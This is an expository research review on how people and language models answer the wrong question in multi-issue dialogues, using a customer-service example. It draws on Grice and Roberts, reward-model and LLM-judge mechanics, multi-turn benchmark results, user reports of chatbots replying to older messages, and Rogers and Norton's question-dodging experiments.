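# Detecting answers that respond to the wrong question in multi-issue dialogues

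## What it means to answer the wrong question

A multi-issue dialogue is a conversation in which two or more questions are open at the same time. Customer service is full of them. Suppose that a customer of an online shop is waiting for a refund on one item and for a replacement for another, a kettle, and has put three questions to the shop's assistant:

- (A) When will the refund reach my bank?
- (B) When will the replacement kettle arrive?
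- (C) Did anyone change the address on my account?

A few messages later, the customer asks about the kettle again. The assistant, who could be a person or a chatbot, replies, "It will arrive by Friday, since banks take three to five working days."

The reply is fluent and on topic, and it may well be true of the refund. But the reason it gives involves the bank, which has no part in delivering the kettle. That reason fits only question A, so the date is for the refund, and the customer still does not know when the kettle will arrive.

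### Target question and misdirected answer

The target question is the question a reply should answer. In the shop it is B, because the customer has just asked it again. Linguists use a related idea, the question under discussion, which is the question that participants expect the current turn to address. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) defines an utterance as relevant if and only if it addresses the question under discussion. Formal models of dialogue also track other pending questions.

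A misdirected answer is a reply that answers a question other than the target question while the speaker presents it as an answer to the target. Two conditions have to hold together:

1. The reply settles, or tries to settle, some question other than the target, and does neither for the target itself.
2. The speaker offers the reply as an answer to the target.

The words "tries to settle" allow for a substitute answer that is itself wrong. If the refund will take two weeks, the reply about Friday is both misdirected and false. Speakers rarely use explicit words like "to answer your question" to present a reply as an answer. Here, the reply comes straight after the question, "it" refers to the thing the customer mentioned, and no phrase such as "on your refund, meanwhile" marks a change of subject. With that phrase added, the same information about banks would be a harmless aside. Motive does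 not matter, so a politician who swaps the question on purpose and a chatbot that loses track of it both give misdirected answers.

It is harder to say what counts as settling a question. The entry *Questions* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one criterion, from a branch of logic called inquisitive semantics, under which a response is a proper answer if and only if it resolves the issue that the question raises. The entry also notes that theorists share no everyday notion of an answer. One of its examples is the reply "Someone over three inches tall" to the question of who was President of the United States in 1978. The reply is true, and most theorists would deny that it is an answer, but at least one counts it as a correct answer.

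Ordinary cases are easier to judge. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011), a set of experiments on question dodging, gave 48 people the text of a debater's answer and four questions it might belong to. The answer was about universal health care, and 94 percent picked the health care question. This is reassuring for the definition because it means readers can largely agree on which question an answer fits. But the debater stuck to one subject for a whole speech, and a one-line reply gives a reader much less to go on.

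*MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of how doctors and language models redirect patients' mistaken questions, includes a working version of the test. Its instructions are to write one sentence stating the exact question the patient asked and another stating the main question the doctor's response addresses, and then to compare them. If the two differ, the response counts as a redirection only if a reader could not reasonably take it as an answer to the original question.

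That last rule is sensible, but in the kettle example one has to apply it to the whole reply. "It will arrive by Friday" is, by itself, a good answer to question B, and the clause about banks is the only evidence that the date belongs to the refund. Without that clause, a reader couldn't tell from the wording whether the assistant took the date from the refund or misread it or made it up. Only the shop's delivery records could show which had happened.

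### Which question takes its place

Sometimes the assistant answers an earlier question again. For example, a customer asks when the kettle will arrive after the assistant has already confirmed that nobody changed the address. The assistant replies, "It's all going to the same address as before, so you're fine." The reply is true, but it repeats the earlier answer and doesn't say when the kettle will arrive.

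The opening reply answers a sibling of the target question, meaning another question under the same broader one. The questions about the refund and the kettle both fall under "What is happening with my purchases?", both need a date as an answer, and "it will arrive by Friday" could answer either. If the assistant had given the refund date earlier in the chat, the reply would also be a repeat, so these categories can overlap.

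The substitute can also be broader or narrower than the target. Roberts defines this relation exactly, saying that one question entails another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. "What do you like?" entails "What food do you like?", so the first is the broader question, or superquestion, and the second is a subquestion. A complete answer to the broader question therefore always answers the narrower one, but an incomplete answer may not. "Jazz" partly answers "What do you like?" without saying anything about what food you like. Similarly, in the shop example, "Your purchases are all going through normally" says something about the purchases in general but leaves out the date that the customer wanted.

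Answers to a narrower question are harder to judge, because answering a subquestion usually helps answer the question above it. "The kettle won't come today" answers "Will it come today?" and rules out one date for question B. On its own, it is a partial answer to B. It becomes misdirected when the assistant presents it as a complete answer, as in "It isn't coming today, so that's your delivery question sorted."

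Multi-part questions allow another swap, in which the assistant puts the answer to one part where the answer to another belongs. Suppose a customer writes, "When will the kettle arrive, and does someone have to sign for it?" Each part is a separate target question. An assistant who replies "Delivery date: an adult must be at home to sign" has made this swap. Explaining the signature rule but forgetting the date is a different kind of fault, an omission.

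### Replies that only look misdirected

A false answer can still respond to the right question. If the kettle is due in two weeks and the assistant says "The kettle will arrive tomorrow", the customer has the wrong date for the right item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in its presidential example, that most theorists would consider "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" an answer, though not the correct one. A misdirected answer can also be entirely true, which matters more for detection because a fact-checker who verifies each statement will pass it.

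A refusal makes it clear that the target question has not been answered. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a founding text in the study of how people mean more than they say, calls this "opting out". The speaker shows openly that he will not cooperate, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. Refusals still count as evasion, the wider class of replies that avoid the target question, whether or not they answer another one. Researchers have sorted evasions in political interviews into labelled types.

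Roberts treats a question as a set of alternatives. A complete answer decides whether each one is true or false, and a partial answer decides at least one. In her example, the world contains only Mary, Alice and Grace. If the question is whom Mary invited, "Mary didn't invite Grace" is a partial answer because it leaves open whether she invited Alice. The logician Wisniewski similarly describes partial answers as replies that narrow the possibilities without resolving the question. "Not before Thursday" is a partial answer about the kettle. A partial answer is often the best a speaker can give, and it follows the norm for reasonable dialogue that Walton (2012) sets out in *Questions and answers in dialogue*: speakers should give a direct answer if they know it, and otherwise be as informative as possible.

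A clarifying question delays the answer to find out which issue the user means. "Do you mean the refund or the kettle?" would have been a good reply if the customer had written only "When will it arrive?" *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) defines a clarification as a response of under 100 words with a single question about some aspect of the user's query. It has separate labels for an answer attempt, a refusal, a hedge that gives different answers for different hypothetical cases, and a discussion that never reaches an answer. It has no separate label for a complete answer to a different question.

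A system can answer the wrong question when it fails to ask a clarifying one. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents over several turns. When the team analyzed the system's errors, they found that it sometimes chose an arbitrary interpretation of an ambiguous question. The documents fully supported the resulting answer, but it did not address what the user meant.

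Indirect answers are the hardest to distinguish from misdirected ones, because both appear to be about something else. In Grice's example, a motorist standing by a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply does not mention petrol, but it would be pointless unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the motorist can infer that he may be able to buy some there. "The courier does your street on Fridays" answers question B in the same way. Such a reply is legitimate because the hearer can use true assumptions to infer an answer to the target question from it. Roberts's theory explicitly allows an utterance to give a partial answer by implying something without asserting it.

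Some replies reject the question by denying something it takes for granted. "We never ordered a replacement, because you chose a refund for the kettle" does this to question B. Philosophers call this a corrective answer, and most do not count it as a direct one. The doctors in *MedRedFlag* similarly replace a patient's mistaken premise and turn to a better question. *XYBench* (2026), which tests how models handle queries built on misconceptions, passes a response if it steers the user from the stated goal to the one the user really has. Such replies depart from the question openly and for the asker's benefit, so a detector that flagged every departure would penalize some of the best answers.

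People do not always agree on these distinctions. In *Toward Dialogue Modeling*, Cruz Blandón, Minnema and colleagues (2019) annotated questions and answers in recorded conversations, using seven answer types. These included denying the assumption, expressing uncertainty, and "unrelated topic", for replies that respond to a question without giving the information it asks for. In one exchange, a speaker asks "When will you guys get off?" and the other begins "My last exam is like ..." before giving up with "I don't know". The exam is relevant to when the holiday starts, but the reply gives no date. Agreement between annotators on the answer types was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For question types it was 0.63. Part of the gap came from earlier disagreements about the question, which carried over to the answer. Choosing among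 seven types is also harder than deciding whether a reply is misdirected, but anyone who collects human labels for misdirected answers should still expect disagreement on borderline cases, especially between indirect answers and misdirected ones.

### Why hearers presume relevance

Grice held that conversation normally rests on a cooperative principle, by which participants expect each other's contributions to suit the purpose of the exchange at the stage where they occur. One of the maxims he placed under it, the maxim of relation, is "Be relevant." In his example, someone mixing ingredients for a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be the right thing at a later stage. The refund date is like the oven cloth, because the customer asked for it once and may ask again, but it is no use at the moment.

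Grice thought people presume relevance partly out of habit, since they learn in childhood to talk this way and it would take effort to stop. He also wanted a stronger reason, that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, because they have an interest in conversations that follow them. He was not certain that he could establish this.

The presumption can make a misdirected answer look like an indirect one. Davies (2000) explains that when an utterance seems not to fit, hearers assume it has a suitable meaning they can infer, rather than taking it for nonsense. The motorist is right to do this with the reply about the garage. The customer can do the same with the kettle reply, by supposing that the shop sends the replacement only once some payment has cleared, so that the bank's three to five days would determine when the kettle comes. That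 assumption is reasonable but false, and by making it the customer repairs the assistant's mistake without noticing it.

Grice's list of ways to fail a maxim includes this danger, since a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. In his tea party example, someone calls Mrs. X an old bag and, after an appalled silence, another guest remarks on the delightful weather. That reply is also irrelevant, but unlike the kettle reply, it is so blatantly irrelevant that everybody understands it as a refusal to discuss the insult.

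The maxim leaves open how relevance shifts during a conversation and how to allow for legitimate changes of subject, which Grice admitted he found exceedingly difficult to say. Both questions come up routinely in multi-issue dialogues. The assistant's reply would have been an excellent answer if the customer's last message had been about the refund.

### Reward models and language-model judges

Much of the judging of chatbot replies now falls to other models. A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgements to give a numerical score to a response, given the conversation before it. The usual recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, starts with pairs. People see one prompt $x$, which can be a whole conversation, together with two responses, and pick the better one. The reward model takes in the prompt and a response $y$ and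 computes a single score $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts two scores into the probability that a person would prefer response 1 to response 2:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. That difference is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the pairs, the average of

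$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This loss is about 0.31 if the chosen response is ahead by 1 and about 1.31 if it is behind by 1, in which case training adjusts the model's parameters to close the gap. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

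Both responses in a training pair belong to the same prompt, so adding an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score changes neither the reward gaps nor the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that this addition does change the difference between a response's score under its own prompt $x$ and its score under a different prompt $x'$. The change is $c(x) - c(x')$, which pairwise training leaves undetermined. The loss therefore does not determine how far a score will fall when a response is placed under the wrong question, so the fall has to be measured.

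The difficulty is different in the shop example. Both candidate replies follow the same conversation, so $c(x)$ cancels out. But that conversation contains all three questions, so a sentence about banks and working days fits it well. Whether the misdirected reply scores lower depends on whether the training pairs trained the model to penalize answering the refund question when the kettle question was the target.

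A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare responses, and it needs no special training. Under the prompt for MT-Bench, an early and influential chat benchmark, the judge compares two assistants and chooses the one that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", or declares a tie. The prompt lists relevance as one factor to consider, along with helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Judges can also rate responses individually. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, had two Claude models give each response a one-digit rating ten times and averaged the ratings.

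The MT-Bench prompt, as printed in the *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook, has a single slot for the user's question, which is enough when there is only one question. In a multi-issue dialogue, whoever runs the evaluation has to decide what to put in the slot. If they put in the whole chat, the judge must identify the target question before it can tell whether a reply answers it.

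### What a missed mismatch costs

The customer who accepts "by Friday" stops asking, stays at home on Friday and does not ring the courier. In Roberts's account, a question remains under discussion until the participants have answered it or found that they cannot. A misdirected answer ends the discussion of question B before either has happened. An outright "I don't know" would have been more useful, because the customer would then have looked elsewhere. Rogers and Norton conclude from their experiments that dodges often leave information people wanted unsaid, and that hardly anyone notices.

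The same oversight can enter training. A labeller might compare two replies to the question about the kettle: the confident sentence about Friday, and "I can't see a delivery date for the kettle yet; I'll ask the warehouse." The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are judgements made under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If this labeller reads quickly and picks the Friday reply, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the misdirected reply's score above the honest one's.

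In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses that score better than average more likely. The update doesn't record which question a response answered. Whether a response answered the right question can therefore affect the chatbot only through the score, and only if the labellers noticed the difference and the reward model learned it from them.

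## How often language models reply to the wrong issue

No known study directly counts how often chatbots answer the wrong question. Such a count would need conversations with several open questions, a label showing which question each reply should answer, and a record of how often the model answered a different one. The closest studies measure whether a model notices a change of topic, whether it completes a task that the user explains in pieces, or how many answers it gets right when asked several questions at once. Users have described chatbots answering an old message instead of the new one, but these complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate because the number of replies without the error is unknown.

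### How an old question gets into a new reply

Each time the user writes, the software sends the language model the conversation so far, and the model writes a continuation. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this arrangement for the company's coding assistant. The model does not ordinarily keep a separate list of what the user still wants to know. When the shop's customer asks about the kettle again, the input also contains the refund question, and only the order and wording of the messages indicate that the customer now wants an answer about the kettle.

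Earlier material then competes with the latest. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), a text gives an item a value and updates it many times, and the model has to report the last value. Its wrong answers are mostly older values, and they come from further back as the number of updates grows. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, earlier information disrupted the recall of later information more than the reverse, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in people. The models openly declined to answer in only 8.6 percent of these failures. A value is much simpler than a question, but the customer's latest message is like the last update because it comes after the competing material and is the one the model should use.

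Unrelated material in the context can also lower accuracy. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues with Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model. They chose short stories whose questions the model answered perfectly when given one story at a time, then put increasing numbers of them in a single context. With eight stories, accuracy fell to around 75 percent. Summarizing the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but removing the oldest ones kept performance stable. A long history might worsen performance simply because of its length, so *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares performance after a history from a different task with performance after one from the same task, and counts only the difference as interference.

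Short follow-ups leave the model to work out what the user means. In an example from *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026), a user discusses a travel plan, changes the subject and then says, "Can you book that hotel?" The model needs the hotel and dates from the earlier thread to understand the request. A bare "When will it arrive?" in the shop also depends on earlier messages. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), topic transitions were among the most error-prone cases for models sorting messages into threads, partly because speakers rarely announce them.

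A voice assistant may not hear the whole question. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. They interrupted each model with a sentence whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" One model, PersonaPlex, needed about 0.6 seconds to shift internally from speaking to listening, and by then the first word had often already been spoken. It responded correctly to 28 percent of the interruptions, or 45 percent when the researchers adjusted its internal activity at the moment of interruption. Their correctness score does not separate replies that stayed on the old topic from other wrong replies.

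The model's earlier answers also influence its next one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that multi-turn maths performance partly recovers when researchers delete the model's past replies from the conversation. In some of the recovered cases, an earlier reply had led the model to misread the task. In others, the model had invented a detail and kept using it for several turns. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a way to find the reply responsible by changing one assistant turn at a time, replaying the user's recorded messages, and checking the effect on later turns. In the shop example, an earlier reply about banks and working days could supply both the date and the reason given in the mistaken answer about the kettle.

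### Noticing that the topic has changed

*Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can identify which part of a conversation the latest message belongs to. Some of its data comes from TopiOCQA, a 2021 dataset of question-and-answer conversations about Wikipedia passages. TopiOCQA predates ChatGPT and was designed around changes of topic. The rest comes from Multi-Session Chat (MSC), a collection of long, informal conversations between people playing personas.

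The team joined the opening of one conversation to the opening of another so that the topic would change at a known point. The first user message from the second conversation is a "pivot", and all other messages count as "refinements" of the current topic. In one version, the new conversation starts without warning. Another adds a cue, as in "switching gears, how long do painter turtle eggs take to hatch". A third varies the pivot's position from the second to the twentieth user turn.

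After each user message except the first, the model had to answer in at most 40 words, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier messages relevant to it. At a pivot the correct list is empty, because everything before it comes from an unrelated conversation. The over-carry rate is the share of pivots where the model listed at least one earlier message.

For the labels, Sinha and colleagues report F1 scores. These combine precision, the share of flagged pivots that are real, with recall, the share of real pivots that the model flags:

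$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect score is 1. The results for the version without cues were as follows.

| Model | TopiOCQA: pivot F1 | TopiOCQA: over-carry | MSC: pivot F1 | MSC: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 | 0.781 | 0.634 | 0.957 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.945 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.295 | 0.991 |
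| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.002 | 0.486 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 0.446 | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.002 | 0.618 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.373 | 0.029 | 0.497 | 0.203 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.006 | 0.703 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.004 | 0.713 | 0.048 |
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.763 | 0.309 |

GPT-4o mini had the best label score on MSC but listed old messages as relevant at every pivot. Gemma and Llama also often recognized a new topic but still carried over the old one. Sinha and colleagues suspect that training for friendly, coherent conversation teaches models to continue the current topic, which would explain why most models over-carry more in casual chat than in factual questions. On MSC, cues raised Llama's label score from 0.548 to 0.774 and cut o3's over-carry from 0.309 to 0.176.

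The low label scores on TopiOCQA seem to come mostly from models labeling refinements as pivots. The test has 625 joined conversations and 5,700 user turns. If each conversation contains one pivot and the scores pool all the turns, GPT-4o's F1 of 0.695 for pivots and 0.943 for refinements imply that it caught nearly all the pivots but also labeled about 550 of the roughly 5,000 other turns as pivots. By the same calculation, Mistral labeled about nine in ten of the other turns as pivots, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as tending to treat the joined conversations as one thread. Some of these turns may really be pivots, because TopiOCQA's original conversations also change topic and the reference labels count all those changes as refinements.

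The team also found that most models' pivot scores fell as the pivot came later. Part of the drop could come from how the score is calculated, because more turns before the pivot give a model more chances to raise a false alarm. A model that catches 90 percent of pivots and wrongly flags 5 percent of other turns has an F1 of 0.86 when there are four other turns for each pivot, but 0.63 when there are nineteen. False alarms can't fully explain the drop, though, since GPT-4o also missed more of the late pivots.

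These figures don't measure how often models answer the wrong question, because a model can list an old message as relevant and still answer the new question. Sinha and colleagues did not score the answers the models gave at each turn, though someone could check which question each one addressed. Their pivots are also more clear-cut than a change of subject in the shop, where the refund and the kettle belong to the same customer and both questions may still be open. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

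### One task told in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measures a related failure on a much larger scale. It takes 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task such as writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and splits each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other details in later messages. Another language model plays the user and selects which piece to reveal next. The conversation ends when the assistant gets the answer right or no pieces are left.

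Across 15 models, performance was on average 39 percent lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0. The rewording accounted for little of the drop, because the models kept about 95 percent of their original performance when they received all the reworded pieces in one message.

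The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model in each condition, which let them split the drop into two parts. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, to a gap of about 50 points. A model that fails in one conversation may therefore do well on a second attempt at the same task, so a single trial is weak evidence of how often it will fail.

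Some of the causes they identify could also produce misdirected answers. Models relied too much on their own earlier wrong attempts, and gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only in part. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the instruction came in pieces over several turns, 65.3 when the user also restated all the earlier pieces at each turn, and 93.0 when it got the complete instruction at once.

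But the study measures success on one issue that the user reveals in pieces, so it only indirectly bounds how often models reply to the wrong issue. In the conversation about Jay's snowballs, the model has no second question to answer by mistake. The 39 percent drop shows how much worse a model can do in a conversation even without that source of confusion. The assistant could answer the shop customer's three questions separately, and the researchers find that tests built from separable subtasks make models look better than their own test does.

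In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.7 percent with complete instructions to 55.4 percent with instructions given in pieces, so newer models still have the problem. Coding was a partial exception. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96 to 93 percent on coding tasks, but from 86.5 to 41.4 percent on tasks that required calling software tools.

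They also tested what happens when the user suggests a change and then drops it, which is closer to a misdirected answer. In their example, a user working out the cost of four bags considers buying two, then decides against it. The right answer is still $300, and $150 would answer the question the user withdrew. A rejected suggestion lowered average accuracy by a further 8.1 points. Two messages of clarification that changed nothing lowered it by 4.4 points, which leaves 3.6 points that extra talk alone does not explain. The new errors often contained the rejected detail. The confusion also occurred without a long conversation. Putting the task, the suggestion and the rejection in a single message still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points compared with the task alone.

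### Several questions in one message

When a customer asks several questions in one message, the model may skip one or merge two answers. The available studies mostly report accuracy, and their results conflict. *DialogueReason* (2025) combined up to ten questions in a prompt for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. Accuracy fell as the number of questions grew. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that accuracy improved with up to 15 questions per prompt, while the number of tokens (word fragments) used per question fell from about 3,800 to about 840. The paper attributes this to reasoning models overthinking questions that are asked alone. For example, a model asked only whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger might spend tokens considering whether the question is a trick.

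The two studies' results may differ because they used different models or questions. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between arithmetic mistakes, missing answers and answers to a neighbouring question. Test-set questions are also easier to keep apart than the shop customer's questions about the refund and the kettle.

A new question can also make a model drop one it has not finished answering. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a medical assistant was answering a question about sensitivity to bright light when the patient interrupted with a different one. All four models left the first answer incomplete in all 30 trials. Without the interruption, three of them never did so and the fourth did in 4 of 30. This is an omission, since the models never went back to the first question. In the other experiments, models tended to return to old topics, so a system can apparently keep addressing settled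 issues and still drop an open question.

### Reports of replies to an older message

Some users' accounts describe the error more closely than any of these experiments do. In *Responses API bug*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that GPT-5 mini, running in a public-facing service, answered the previous question although the current one was completely different. The reply nearly repeated the one before it and cited two files that had appeared in that earlier response but were missing from the latest search results. The developer had noticed the problem several times that day but could not easily reproduce it.

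*Strange Repetitive Behavior and Conversation Drift Observed in GPT-5.1* describes a case in which a user asked a new question and the model responded to one from five hours earlier, which it had already answered. In *GPT 5.5 acted upon stale information/wrong message instead of latest message*, KamilTheDev reports a similar case in an April 2026 version of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. After the model had fixed a problem with file IDs, the user asked how to reword a rule. The model replied that the file IDs were broken and that it was starting to fix them.

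*Chat responds to previous questions (cumulative prompt)* concerns a model from outside OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor. When the user asked a third question, the model answered the first and second again. It also answered the third, so the reply was repetitive but not misdirected.

It is often unclear whether the model or the software around it is at fault. In *Agent do not what was asked Codex 5.3*, someone who appears to work for Cursor says that the agent runs the right searches for the current request, but its final message comes from an earlier turn. The fault is intermittent, more common in long conversations and not tied to any one model. The user in *Codex “Stop” works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction* also suspects that the software failed to end the old run. Schmalbach, in *OpenAI models answer an older prompt instead of the current one*, blames the models,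 because similar complaints cover several GPT-5 variants and do not point to one broken version of the software. That argument is weak, since a fault in shared software could produce the same pattern. The developer's stray file citations fit both explanations, since the model could have copied them from its previous reply or the service could have mixed up the two turns.

None of these reports gives a rate, and they probably overrepresent coding sessions. Schmalbach notes that programmers work through long, structured tasks and can easily tell when a reply belongs to an earlier step. A customer waiting for both a refund and a kettle doesn't have that structure to help them notice a reply about the wrong issue.

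## How often people notice that the question was not answered

People can miss a misdirected answer even when they heard the question just before it. The main evidence comes from four experiments by Rogers and Norton that used mock political debates. One speaker always gave the same speech about health care, and only the question before it changed. When the question was about drugs, between a third and three-quarters of listeners could not pick it from a list of four afterwards, unless the researchers had told them to watch for dodges or had kept the question on the screen.

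### Four experiments with the same speech

In Study 1, 333 people watched a four-minute video online. The first speaker answered a question about education. The second was asked about either health care or America's drug problem. Either way, he began, "I am glad you asked me about this", and went on to talk about the cost of care. He first said "health care" about two-thirds of the way through. Until then, listeners who had heard the drug question could take "the care that they need" to mean addiction treatment. Afterwards, the listeners had to identify the second speaker's question from four options: education, health care, the drug problem and the War on Terror.

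When the question was about health care, 85 percent chose correctly, compared with 45 percent when it was about drugs. In the drug case, 40 percent chose health care instead.

Listeners' recall of the question depended heavily on their instructions. Rogers and Norton told some listeners to attend to whether they liked the speakers, told others to attend to whether the speakers answered their questions, and gave the rest no goal. After the drug question, 25 percent of those judging the speakers chose the correct question, compared with 39 percent of those without a goal and 69 percent of those checking the answers.

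Study 2 used audio and added the question about the War on Terror, which a separate group had rated as much less similar to health care than the drug problem was. Study 3 returned to video and added a version in which the speaker answered the health care question in the same words, but with pauses and many "um"s and "uh"s. In both studies, listeners also rated how much they trusted and liked the speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed. Rogers and Norton combined these into one rating from 1 to 6.

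| Study | Question put to the speaker | Delivery | Listeners who recalled the question | Mean rating of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Health care | Fluent | 82% | 3.46 |
| 2 | Drug problem | Fluent | 54% | 3.28 |
| 2 | War on Terror | Fluent | 70% | 2.75 |
| 3 | Health care | Fluent | 84% | 3.31 |
| 3 | Health care | Halting | 84% | 2.78 |
| 3 | Drug problem | Fluent | 67% | 3.24 |

Listeners rated the speaker lower when he answered a question about terrorism with a speech about health care, but not significantly lower when he gave that speech in answer to a question about drugs. In Study 3, they preferred a smooth speaker who answered the wrong question to a halting one who answered the right question. If people who rate chatbots react in the same way, they could prefer a polished reply to the wrong question over a clumsy reply to the right one. But the halting speaker differed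 only in his delivery, with "um"s that a written reply would not have, so the result may not carry over to text.

Study 4 tested a remedy that some television networks have used: keeping the text of the question on screen while the speaker answers. With the text on screen, 88 percent of listeners recalled the drug question, compared with 39 percent without the text. For the health care question, the figures were 95 and 85 percent.

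### Why listeners might miss it

Rogers and Norton start from the limits of attention, citing an experiment in which people counting basketball passes often fail to see a man in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Debate listeners also have a second task, because people automatically judge whether they like and trust anyone new. And listeners assume that answers are relevant, as Grice described, so they give a speaker the benefit of the doubt unless his answer is far off the subject.

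The experiments support parts of this account better than others. Recall rose when listeners had a reason to check the answer, which fits a shortage of attention. The evidence that people judge the speaker by default is weaker. It rests on the lack of a significant difference in recall between the group without a goal (39 percent) and the group judging the speakers (25 percent). With about 50 people in each group, a true gap of 30 points would also be consistent with the data. Rogers and Norton say further research needs to confirm the causal path. They also suggest that the answer might alter listeners' memory of the question.

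A simpler explanation is that the speech may be vague enough to suit either question. This seems unlikely, because 94 percent of readers in the pretest described earlier matched the text of the speech to the health care question. But those readers had never heard the drug question, so the result shows that the speech fits health care best, not that someone expecting an answer about drugs would find it out of place.

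### What recalling the question measures

None of the four studies reports asking listeners whether the speaker had answered the question. They count recalling the drug question as detecting the dodge, but a person can remember a question without comparing it with the answer. In Study 2, listeners who recalled the question about terrorism rated the speaker much lower than those who did not (a correlation of −0.49). After the drug question, recall and rating were almost unrelated (0.08), even though 54 percent of listeners recalled the question. Some of them may have noticed the dodge and not minded. Others probably still took the speech as an answer, in which case the 54 percent figure overstates how many noticed.

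The measure can also err in the other direction, because a listener may notice that a speaker isn't answering the question but forget what the question was two minutes later.

This matters most for Study 4. A question that stays on the screen for a whole speech is easier to memorize, so recall would probably have risen even if nobody had compared the question with the answer. Todd Rogers said in Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* that with the text on screen "everybody detected what was going on", but the experiment showed only that 88 percent remembered the question. The same article reports that almost none of the listeners in the drug condition could remember the question, but in the experiments 39 to 67 percent did so without help or special instructions.

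Guessing is a further complication, since a listener who remembers nothing has one chance in four of choosing correctly. Suppose that a share $k$ of listeners remember the question and the rest choose at random. The share $p$ who choose correctly is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For $p = 0.39$, this gives $k \approx 0.19$, so only about 19 percent of listeners would have remembered the question, and another 20 percent would have guessed correctly. Among listeners who were judging the speakers, recall was 25 percent, which gives $k = 0$.

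In Study 4, 61 percent of listeners chose a wrong option after hearing the drug question without text on screen. Random guessing would have spread those answers evenly, with about 20 percent for each of the three wrong options, but 44 percent chose health care and only 17 percent chose education or the War on Terror combined. People who had forgotten the question seem to have inferred it from the speech, much as the readers in the pretest did. If they chose the drug problem only as often as each of the two unpopular options, about 8.5 percent of listeners were right by luck and roughly 30 percent remembered. But the drug problem is closer to health care than the other two are, so people who had forgotten may have chosen it more often. No correction is safe without knowing how people guess, so it is better to treat the 39 percent who chose correctly as a ceiling on how many remembered.

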